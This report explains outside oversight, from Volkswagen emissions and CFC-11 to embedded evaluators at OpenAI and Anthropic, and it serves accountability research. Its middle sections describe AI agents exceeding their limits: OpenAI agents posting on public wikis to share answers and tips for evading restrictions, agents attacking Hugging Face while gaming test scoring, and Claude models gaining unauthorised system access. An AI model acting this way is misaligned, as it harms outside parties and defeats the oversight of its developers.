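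Regulators normally tested a car on rollers in a laboratory, where it followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The engineers instead put portable instruments in the back of each car, connected them to the exhaust pipe and drove around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove the Passat to Seattle and back. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that limit, or roughly 1 to 2.5 grams per mile, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, except on hilly rural roads.

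A high reading on the road could have meant a faulty instrument or a broken car. The BMW's results made a faulty instrument unlikely. The engineers also tested both Volkswagens on rollers at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, and both passed, so their exhaust-cleaning equipment worked. The cars were evidently cleaning their exhaust much less on the road than in the laboratory, but the engineers did not know why. They had tested only one car of each model, and in their report of May 2014 they accused nobody and called the cars A, B and C.

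The engineers had already presented the results that spring at a conference in San Diego that regulators attended. The council also sent the report to the Air Resources Board and the EPA. When the agencies asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. The Air Resources Board tested updated cars in 2015 and found that they still emitted too much. The agencies then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the difference.

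In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against supervisors' instructions, told California officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently during a test. The company formally admitted this on 3 September, and the EPA made it public on 18 September. Software in about 11 million cars worldwide detected tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on full exhaust cleaning only during them. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

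Someone inside Volkswagen did eventually speak, but by then regulators had questioned the company for 15 months and taken their own measurements. They could also keep its new cars off the market. The nonprofit and the university lacked that power, but they produced a number that Volkswagen had to explain to the regulators.

### CFC-11 and the foam factories

Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required every country to stop producing it for such uses by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but those emissions should shrink over time.

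Scientists can estimate how much CFC-11 the world emits without visiting a factory. Natural processes, mainly sunlight high in the atmosphere, destroy about 2 percent of it each year. If emissions stopped, the total in the air would fall by the whole of that amount. When it falls by less, new emissions have made up the difference:

*emissions = amount destroyed in a year − amount by which the total fell*

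In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although governments were reporting almost no production. Changes in the winds could explain part of the slowdown but probably not all of it. At a station in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases in air from eastern Asia, which suggested that the new emissions came from there. The researchers could not tell from the measurements which factory was responsible, or why anyone would make a banned gas.

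The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that often works undercover, looked for the factories by asking Chinese foam companies what they used. In its July 2018 report, *Blowing It*, the group said that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11. Some said it was cheaper and better than the legal alternatives, and that its use was common in the industry.

On its own, this was weak evidence for a global problem. A salesman may exaggerate, and 18 companies are a small part of China's foam industry. But the group calculated that if the practice was as common as the companies said, it would account for most of the extra emissions that Montzka's team had found. The group could check the companies' claims against the total from the air samples, and it learned from the companies the country, product and motive, which air samples could not show.

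In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and reported closing illegal production. In 2021 two more studies in *Nature* found that emissions had dropped sharply by 2019. Outsiders could therefore confirm the improvement with the same method that had exposed the problem, without relying on the government's word.

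### The search for AI agents on the open web

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. If they write on public websites, they leave records that a company cannot easily withdraw. In late August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, four researchers searched for such records. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale; Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader; Spencer Kitts; and Thomas Larsen. They had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*).

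*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes the researchers' account of their search. They began by asking whether other agents were active on the internet and tried several ways of finding them. One was to ask Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website an agent with restricted access might still be able to write on. Its answers included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis, which any visitor can edit. The researchers wrote a script to examine each category and asked the model for well-known examples. The software that DseWiki appears to use was second on its list of wikis. According to *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the researchers also asked Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, where it would look for message boards if it went rogue. These questions may have worked because AI models tend to suggest the same places.

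DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that people had edited about 20 times in the past decade. The researchers' report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki), dates the agents' first successful post there to 24 May 2026. The agents were working on timed tasks, usually a series of five questions, that required them to look up facts on the web. OpenAI had apparently meant them to read the internet but not to write on it. They used the wiki to pass each other answers and share advice on getting past OpenAI's restrictions. Willison writes that on 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and deleted them as spam. The agents kept posting, and their activity jumped on 16 June.

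#### How the researchers tied the edits to OpenAI

The speed of the edits and the narrow technical questions convinced the researchers that they were looking at AI agents. It was harder to show whose agents they were. The evidence for that, which Reuters described in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*, came from three places.

- **Names.** About half of the users had names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anybody could have chosen such a name, and a model can be wrong about who made it.
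- **Network addresses.** Most of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, 98.5 percent of them according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do a great many other companies.
- **Visitors.** The wiki publicly logs the addresses of people who visit it. Addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and the edits stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-linked addresses visited.

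The visits are the strongest part of this evidence. An impostor could have rented space on Azure and invented the names, but would have had trouble getting dozens of OpenAI addresses to visit an obscure German wiki two months before anyone had written about it. Even so, the researchers presented the link to OpenAI as an educated guess. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents were its own.

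The logs could show that people at OpenAI had looked at the wiki, but not what those people concluded or whom they told. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. The CFC-11 case similarly combined dates from a public record with an explanation from people. In its statement after the story, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

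#### Why the counts differ

News stories about the same investigation gave figures between 15,000 and 18,000.

| Figure | What it seems to count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 13,000 | Agents' edits in the busiest week, from 16 June | Willison |
| More than 15,000 | Agents' edits on DseWiki | The Jerusalem Post |
| Nearly 17,000 | Agents' edits on DseWiki | ICTbusiness |
| About 18,000 | Agents' posts on all the sites in the researchers' data | collusion.wiki |

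The figures are compatible, since "more than 15,000" is a cautious way to describe nearly 17,000, and the remaining thousand or so posts were probably on other sites. Some of the confusion comes from news reports, including those by ICTbusiness and Ars Technica, that put all 18,000 posts on DseWiki. The researchers wrote that the agents used several sites, with most of the activity on DseWiki.

All these totals are probably too low, because DseWiki keeps a permanent copy only of edits longer than 64 characters, and some deleted pages on the various sites can't be recovered. Ars Technica also reports 3,700 different names, but the number of agents may differ because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

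#### What the researchers released and what they could not know

The researchers published almost all the surviving posts on their own website, where anyone can browse or download them. They rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history and tried to remove personal information. Readers can use this copy instead of visiting the original wiki, which would publish their network addresses too. Willison turned the download into a searchable database within hours of publication. Outsiders can therefore check most of what the report says about the posts, but they cannot fully check how the researchers separated agents from people, because the released data leaves out nearly all the edits they attributed to humans.

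The researchers acknowledge gaps in their report. They could see what the agents posted but not why, because only OpenAI has the agents' "chain of thought", the written record of their reasoning. They did not know whether OpenAI was training the models or testing them. They inferred from the timing that OpenAI had stopped the activity. They believed these were different agents from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI also said the two events were unrelated. Willison also asks how so many agents came to choose the same wiki, which is not clear from the posts.

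#### How volunteers extended the search

Because the data was public, other people could use it to look for more agent activity. Within a few hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing sites that the report had missed. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that he gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases in the posts. He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which soon listed likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

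The evidence for the list was weaker than for the original report. Most of the sites had only a handful of posts, nobody had independently confirmed many of them, and the volunteers could not link most of them to any company. But other people were finding similar things. The original researchers added ten sites to their report. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported more than ten new sites, citing six separate sets of investigators and data that Reuters had reviewed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported at least 12 on the same day. These lists probably overlap, so their totals can't simply be added together.

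The better reports also avoided exaggerating the behaviour. Satter and Seetharaman wrote that it fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. One researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had been collecting crime statistics from an FBI website in unauthorised ways. The researchers stressed that the statistics were public and that the agents had not broken into a private FBI database.

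Later that month, the research organisation Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined a web security service's public records and found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. They graded the evidence as higher or moderate confidence and released the data. They dated the start of agent activity to 6 March 2026 or earlier, more than two months before the first post on DseWiki. They also described three attempts to hack public data providers, which is more serious than posting on a wiki. They linked at least some of the activity, but not all of it, to OpenAI's agents.

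By October the search had moved beyond OpenAI. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes a large group of agents that spent eleven days trying to answer questions about places in China. The agents ran on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud platform, and their setup was consistent with that of Hunyuan, Tencent's AI division. Some of them identified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, but the volunteers thought this was probably a mistake. If so, anyone relying on the names alone would have blamed the wrong company. The volunteers also exchanged messages with the agents and asked them questions. That may have produced useful clues, but it could also have changed the behaviour they were recording, so it is safer to save a full copy of the evidence before making contact.

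These searches can find only what agents leave in public, so they would miss an agent that misbehaved inside a company's own network or wrote nothing down. Finding an incident also does not establish that a company broke a rule. Volkswagen's cars had to meet a limit of 0.07 grams per mile, and CFC-11 was banned, but Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those on the wiki.

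### Comparing promises with conduct

The most detailed safety rules for AI developers are often the ones they wrote for themselves, which SB 53 makes binding on the largest companies. Any careful reader with an internet connection can check whether a company has kept them, roughly as follows.

1. Save a dated copy of the framework that was in force on the day the model came out. A developer may revise the text later.
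2. Choose a clause and separate its condition from its duty. In "if a model reaches level X, we will apply safeguard Y before release", the condition is reaching X and the duty is applying Y.
3. Search the system card for evidence of each. The card may state that the model reached level X and describe different safeguards, or none.
4. Record the exact words of the clause beside the matching passage, or note that there is no such passage. "The card does not report Y" is a claim that any reader can check. "The company did not do Y" is a larger claim that the card alone cannot prove.
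5. Send the comparison to the developer and record its answer. It may point to a document that the group missed, or it may read the clause differently.

The most useful clauses state a clear condition and a specific duty. Almost any conduct satisfies a promise to take "appropriate" measures, so a company that makes vague promises is harder to catch breaking them. A low number of violations may therefore reflect a weak framework.

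#### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its safety policy at the time. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three kinds of test it was given, which covered hacking puzzles, security flaws in web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI wrote that these results did not prove the model was High, but that it could not rule out the possibility and was taking precautions.

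The Midas Project accepted that classification and looked for the duties that came with it. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cyber risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release. The system card does describe cybersecurity safeguards, but it presents them as a way to "impede and disrupt threat actors" (people who might misuse the model), not as a way to prevent misbehaviour by the model itself.

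OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The dispute comes down to the condition:

- *The Midas Project's reading:* high cyber capability is enough to require the safeguards.
- *OpenAI's reading:* the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had included a statement in the GPT-5.3-Codex safety report to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode sponsored SB 53 and wants it enforced, so his reading is not neutral, and OpenAI's is not either. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

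The timing matters legally because SB 53 requires a developer to explain any material change to its framework. OpenAI would have had that duty if the statement in the safety report added a second condition to the rule, but not if it only explained what the rule had always meant. The act also excuses false statements about compliance that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception would not obviously help a company that had failed to follow the framework itself.

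Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It said that indirect tests had found no such ability and that its internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI also advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks".

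OpenAI seems to have handled its uncertainty differently in the two areas. It assumed the model had a dangerous cybersecurity ability because it could not rule one out. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it assumed the model did not have the ability. There could be a good reason for the difference, since the model passed every cybersecurity threshold and, according to OpenAI, did not show long-range autonomy on the indirect tests. An outsider would need to know how demanding the indirect tests were to judge this.

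#### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The group based its claim on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, in which the company promised to assign every new model a tier for each of four risks. The group said assessments were missing for OpenAI's latest models, especially for the risk of losing control of them.

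Nolan and Forlini found no mention of the tiers, and no sections matching the four risks, in the system cards for OpenAI's major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. This finding is easier to check than the February claim. The framework applies to every new model, so a reader only has to look for the tiers in each card and doesn't have to interpret a disputed condition.

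OpenAI maintained that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach to serious risks, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. It said the newer framework "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements".

That answer is reasonable for cybersecurity, although readers have to guess which tier a "critical" model belongs in. It works less well for loss of control, because according to the Midas Project the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk. Harmful manipulation may have the same problem, because the February system card reports on biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, none of which is an obvious substitute for it.

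OpenAI could make a better defence by arguing that the framework promises to assign tiers, not necessarily to publish them. The company may have assigned them internally. But SB 53 also requires OpenAI to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. If OpenAI assessed loss of control as a catastrophic risk, it should have published a summary, and if it did not assess it, it seems to have broken its own framework. OpenAI could settle much of this by releasing the tiers and the dates it assigned them.

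#### Grok Code Fast 1

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, used the same method on xAI before SB 53 took effect. xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 soon afterwards. Stein-Perlman concluded that xAI was violating the policy by releasing the model, and said it was "trying to do so quietly". The Information reported his finding that autumn and agreed with it based on company documents.

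Nobody could have penalised xAI under the act for this, because the policy was still voluntary when the model came out.

#### Whether any authority has ruled

By 5 December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly ruled on either of the Midas Project's claims against OpenAI. In February the California attorney general's office, which would have to bring any case, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not comment on investigations, or even confirm or deny that one existed. It has not said whether the inquiry behind its autumn subpoena to OpenAI covers the missing risk tiers.

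## Inspection by agreement with the developer

OpenAI's system cards don't show whether the company assigned the missing risk tiers but didn't publish them. Someone with access to the right internal files could probably find out in an afternoon. Some developers now let third-party evaluators see material that no records request or web search would reach, and in return the developers set terms on what the evaluators may examine and publish.

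The company benefits because a favourable finding from outsiders carries more weight than the same finding from its own staff, but only if the outsiders could have published an unfavourable one. Whether they could depends mostly on seven terms of the agreement.

| Term | What a reader should check |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the evaluators may examine the company's decisions or only its models |
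| Duration | Whether they had time to follow up a surprising result |
| Choice of data | Whether they picked the records or the company did |
| Payment | Whether the company pays them and could stop after a bad report |
| Redaction | What the company may remove, and on what grounds |
| Right to publish | Whether the company can block the whole report |
| Right to say what is missing | Whether they can reveal that the company removed something, and how much it mattered |

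The last term costs a company very little. Without it, readers will assume that the published evidence is all the evidence there was.

### Oversight by order at Millstone

George Galatis was a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran three Millstone reactors in Waterford, Connecticut. In 1992 he noticed that crews at Millstone 1 moved all the fuel into a cooling pool at every refuelling, although the plant's safety analysis assumed that only about a third would normally go there. They also moved the fuel sooner after shutdown than the rules allowed, when it was hotter. Galatis spent about three years trying to get managers to deal with this. In August 1995 he and a local group, We the People, petitioned the NRC, and in March 1996 *Time* put his story on its cover.

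The NRC found that Northeast Utilities had often ignored or punished employees who reported problems. All three of the company's reactors had shut down by the spring of 1996, and the commission would not let any of them restart without its approval. That October it ordered the company to bring in an independent firm to oversee how it handled employees' safety concerns. The company proposed and paid Little Harbor Consultants, but the NRC had to approve the firm and its work plan, and did so in 1997. The consultants interviewed employees, examined how managers had dealt with particular complaints, and reported to both the NRC and the company.

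Their early assessments were often critical. By spring 1998 they considered conditions good enough for a restart, and Millstone 3 was running again that summer. The NRC lifted the order in March 1999, after about two years of oversight. Millstone 2 restarted a couple of months later, but Millstone 1 never did.

The consultants deserve only part of the credit, since Northeast Utilities had also replaced senior managers and was losing a great deal of money while the reactors stood idle. The consultants were credible, even though the company paid them, because the NRC decided when their work was finished, so the company could not get rid of them by letting a contract expire.

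### How Cochrane got the Tamiflu reports

The researchers who wanted Roche's data on the influenza drug Tamiflu turned down the company's first offer. Governments had stockpiled the drug partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia. In 2006 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had supported that belief, relying on a pooled analysis of ten Roche-funded trials. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that only two of the ten had appeared in full in medical journals.

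Tom Jefferson and the other Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the rest of the data. Roche offered data on the condition that they sign a confidentiality agreement and keep its existence secret, and they refused. In December 2009 they published a new review in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, without the eight unpublished trials, and said they were no longer confident that Tamiflu reduced complications. The journal published its own investigation alongside the review.

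Roche then promised full reports on the trials but sent only the first part of each, about 3,200 pages in total. In 2011 the European Medicines Agency, which had copies of many of the reports, released about 25,000 pages. The *BMJ* kept pressing Roche by publishing their correspondence, and in 2013 the company handed over 77 full reports.

The resulting review came out in April 2014. In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence that the drug prevented pneumonia, partly because many trials had not confirmed pneumonia with an X-ray. They did find that Tamiflu caused nausea and vomiting.

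Roche disputed these conclusions. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, funded by a group that Roche supported, reported in *The Lancet* that the drug did reduce hospital admissions. In 2023 Hanula and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that they had found no such benefit. Scientists still disagreed about the drug, but both sides could now use trial data that Roche had withheld. If the reviewers had signed the agreement in 2009, they would have seen some of the data years earlier, but they could not have told readers on what terms.

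### Six days at OpenAI

Until recently, AI developers often wrote the accounts of outside tests themselves. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders write their own account of a serious incident.

That incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part after finding a way to exchange messages during a hacking test. They were apparently looking mainly for clues about how the test would score them.

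OpenAI investigated the incident and asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working under contract to METR. OpenAI's 37-page report and the outsiders' 91-page analysis both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the investigators' terms in unusual detail.

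They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done, along with enough computing capacity to analyse them quickly. Its staff answered questions and collected data on request. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and on seven agreed questions. It did not cover

- earlier incidents during training,
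- the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure,
- how OpenAI investigated the incident,
- what OpenAI planned to do to prevent another one, or
- whether the claims in OpenAI's report, which the investigators had not seen before publication, were true.

These limits matter to anyone looking for a safety lapse. The investigators could explain what the agents did in July but had no mandate to ask what managers had done about the two employees' earlier warnings.

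OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove anything else that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each deletion. A redaction summary statement at the top of the report says that, apart from what the text notes, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This assurance is useful, and the investigators were free to withhold it, but readers still have to trust their judgement of what was important. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in places after hearing from OpenAI, and the statement doesn't cover those changes.

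Wijk and colleagues list other limits. They had to reconstruct the timing of messages, and some of their counts depend on automatic sorting that could be wrong. While they were there, OpenAI was still working out what had happened. They call their answers to the seven questions preliminary but describe the exercise as an excellent precedent for investigating such incidents.

A fuller investigation would need more than transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, METR would also like models to be retrained without parts of that data, to see which parts caused the behaviour. The six-day visit excluded the earlier training incidents, so METR could report far more about how OpenAI's agents reasoned than about why they had come to reason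 that way.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models and has asked METR to review several of them. In an early review, METR (2026) examined an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Later reviews show more clearly what an outsider gains from seeing the unredacted version.

In a risk report in August 2026, Anthropic judged that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. They put less weight on its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far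 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. After seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured and could not have known it.

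The terms of this review were poor. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal risk report and could not check it against Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic could have removed any passage or vetoed publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only small changes after Anthropic's comments, none of them to its conclusions.

The next assessment involved much better access and much heavier redaction. METR received a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

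Most of the evidence behind that disagreement is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content.

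METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A reader can usually accept a summary of a clear test result, but when experts who have seen all the evidence are unsure what it means, other experts would need to see it too before they could challenge the conclusion.

Inspection also helped in a way that nobody seems to have planned, because gathering records for an outside reader led Anthropic to a case it had missed. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing files for METR. Those files contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment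 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### The promises of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Within a week, outside experts set conditions for the arrangement in a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

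Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators is weaker. A company could fulfill the pledge by hiring one evaluator for one narrow test, whereas an employee can look around and notice things that nobody thought to put in a contract.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, though Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

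OpenAI first published principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception.

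| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months; Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error; a second study of monitoring is likely | The first phase concentrates on that one run |
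| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Some of these terms are good. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish which requests for more access OpenAI approved or refused. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

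The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious weakness. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the July attack was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. METR and Redwood were able to write about that model in August. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal prototype this winter, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

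The rule on employees' statements would have hampered the consultants at Millstone, who depended heavily on what workers told them. It protects OpenAI from having a casual remark published as a finding, and Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But an employee who knows that the company must approve a statement may be less willing to make it, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly over contact with outsiders.

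Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, even if it satisfies the accord. Other safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, the nonprofit whose founder helped find OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

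By early December, Anthropic had given METR access on roughly the promised terms, and METR had published substantial findings. OpenAI had signed narrower agreements. Transluce and Apollo are unlikely to report before 2027, and it is too early to know how OpenAI will use its power to redact.

### Access against the freedom to publish

The argument for accepting restrictions is that some evidence exists only inside the company. People with access only to public documents could not have learned that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, or read a thousand transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. There are also good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious users and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A transcript that explains how to break into a company's servers shouldn't be published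 while the flaw is still open, so it makes sense to give a developer time to fix a security hole first. There is much less reason to delay publishing a finding that managers ignored a warning.

Cotra (2026) argues for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a month after helping to investigate OpenAI from the inside. She thinks outside groups can usefully verify a company's claims, but worries that the field is trying to audit things it doesn't yet know how to measure, such as whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can check private books against public standards and report the result. If those standards don't exist yet, researchers have to develop them by criticising one another's evidence, so they need to be able to see it.

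SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that any authority it has there lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The last point is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but those supervisors work for an agency that can restrict what a bank does.

METR's published work has been critical of Anthropic even though METR depends on the company for access. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and reported that the company had removed most of the best evidence. On balance the access has been worth having, because without it the public would know less about both companies. It would not be worth having if it led developers to publish less themselves or discouraged the groups that work without permission. The researchers who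 found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, for example, didn't have to ask any company what they could publish.

A sensible evaluator would insist on publishing its main conclusions and disclosing what the company removed, and would turn down the agreement if the company refused. Turning down a company's terms was easier for the Tamiflu reviewers because a European regulator held copies of many of the reports and eventually released them. An evaluator who rejects an AI developer's terms has no similar alternative source, since California keeps the assessments it receives confidential.

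## Verifying documents and claims

A watchdog group that obtains a document, whether from an insider, a court file or a public website, has to check separately whether it is genuine, whether it is complete, and whether it shows what the group thinks it shows. Confirming one of these is little evidence of the others. The 3,200 pages that Roche first sent the Tamiflu reviewers were genuine, but they contained only the opening part of each trial report. An engineer's e-mail that calls a test "a disaster" may be genuine and complete but refer to a demonstration that crashed in front of a customer rather than to a safety problem.

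### The order of the checks

1. Trace the document's provenance, meaning who made it, who held it and how it reached the group. Record the date it arrived and leave an untouched copy with a lawyer.
2. Look for contradictions inside it, such as totals that don't add up or a weekday that doesn't match its date. Read the metadata, the hidden information in a file that can record its author and when somebody created it.
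3. Find a second source who doesn't depend on the first. Ask what happened, without showing the document or suggesting the answer.
4. Ask an expert what the document shows before explaining what the group suspects.
5. Put the specific claims to the operator and give it time to answer. Describe the contents instead of sending the file, which may carry marks that identify the source.
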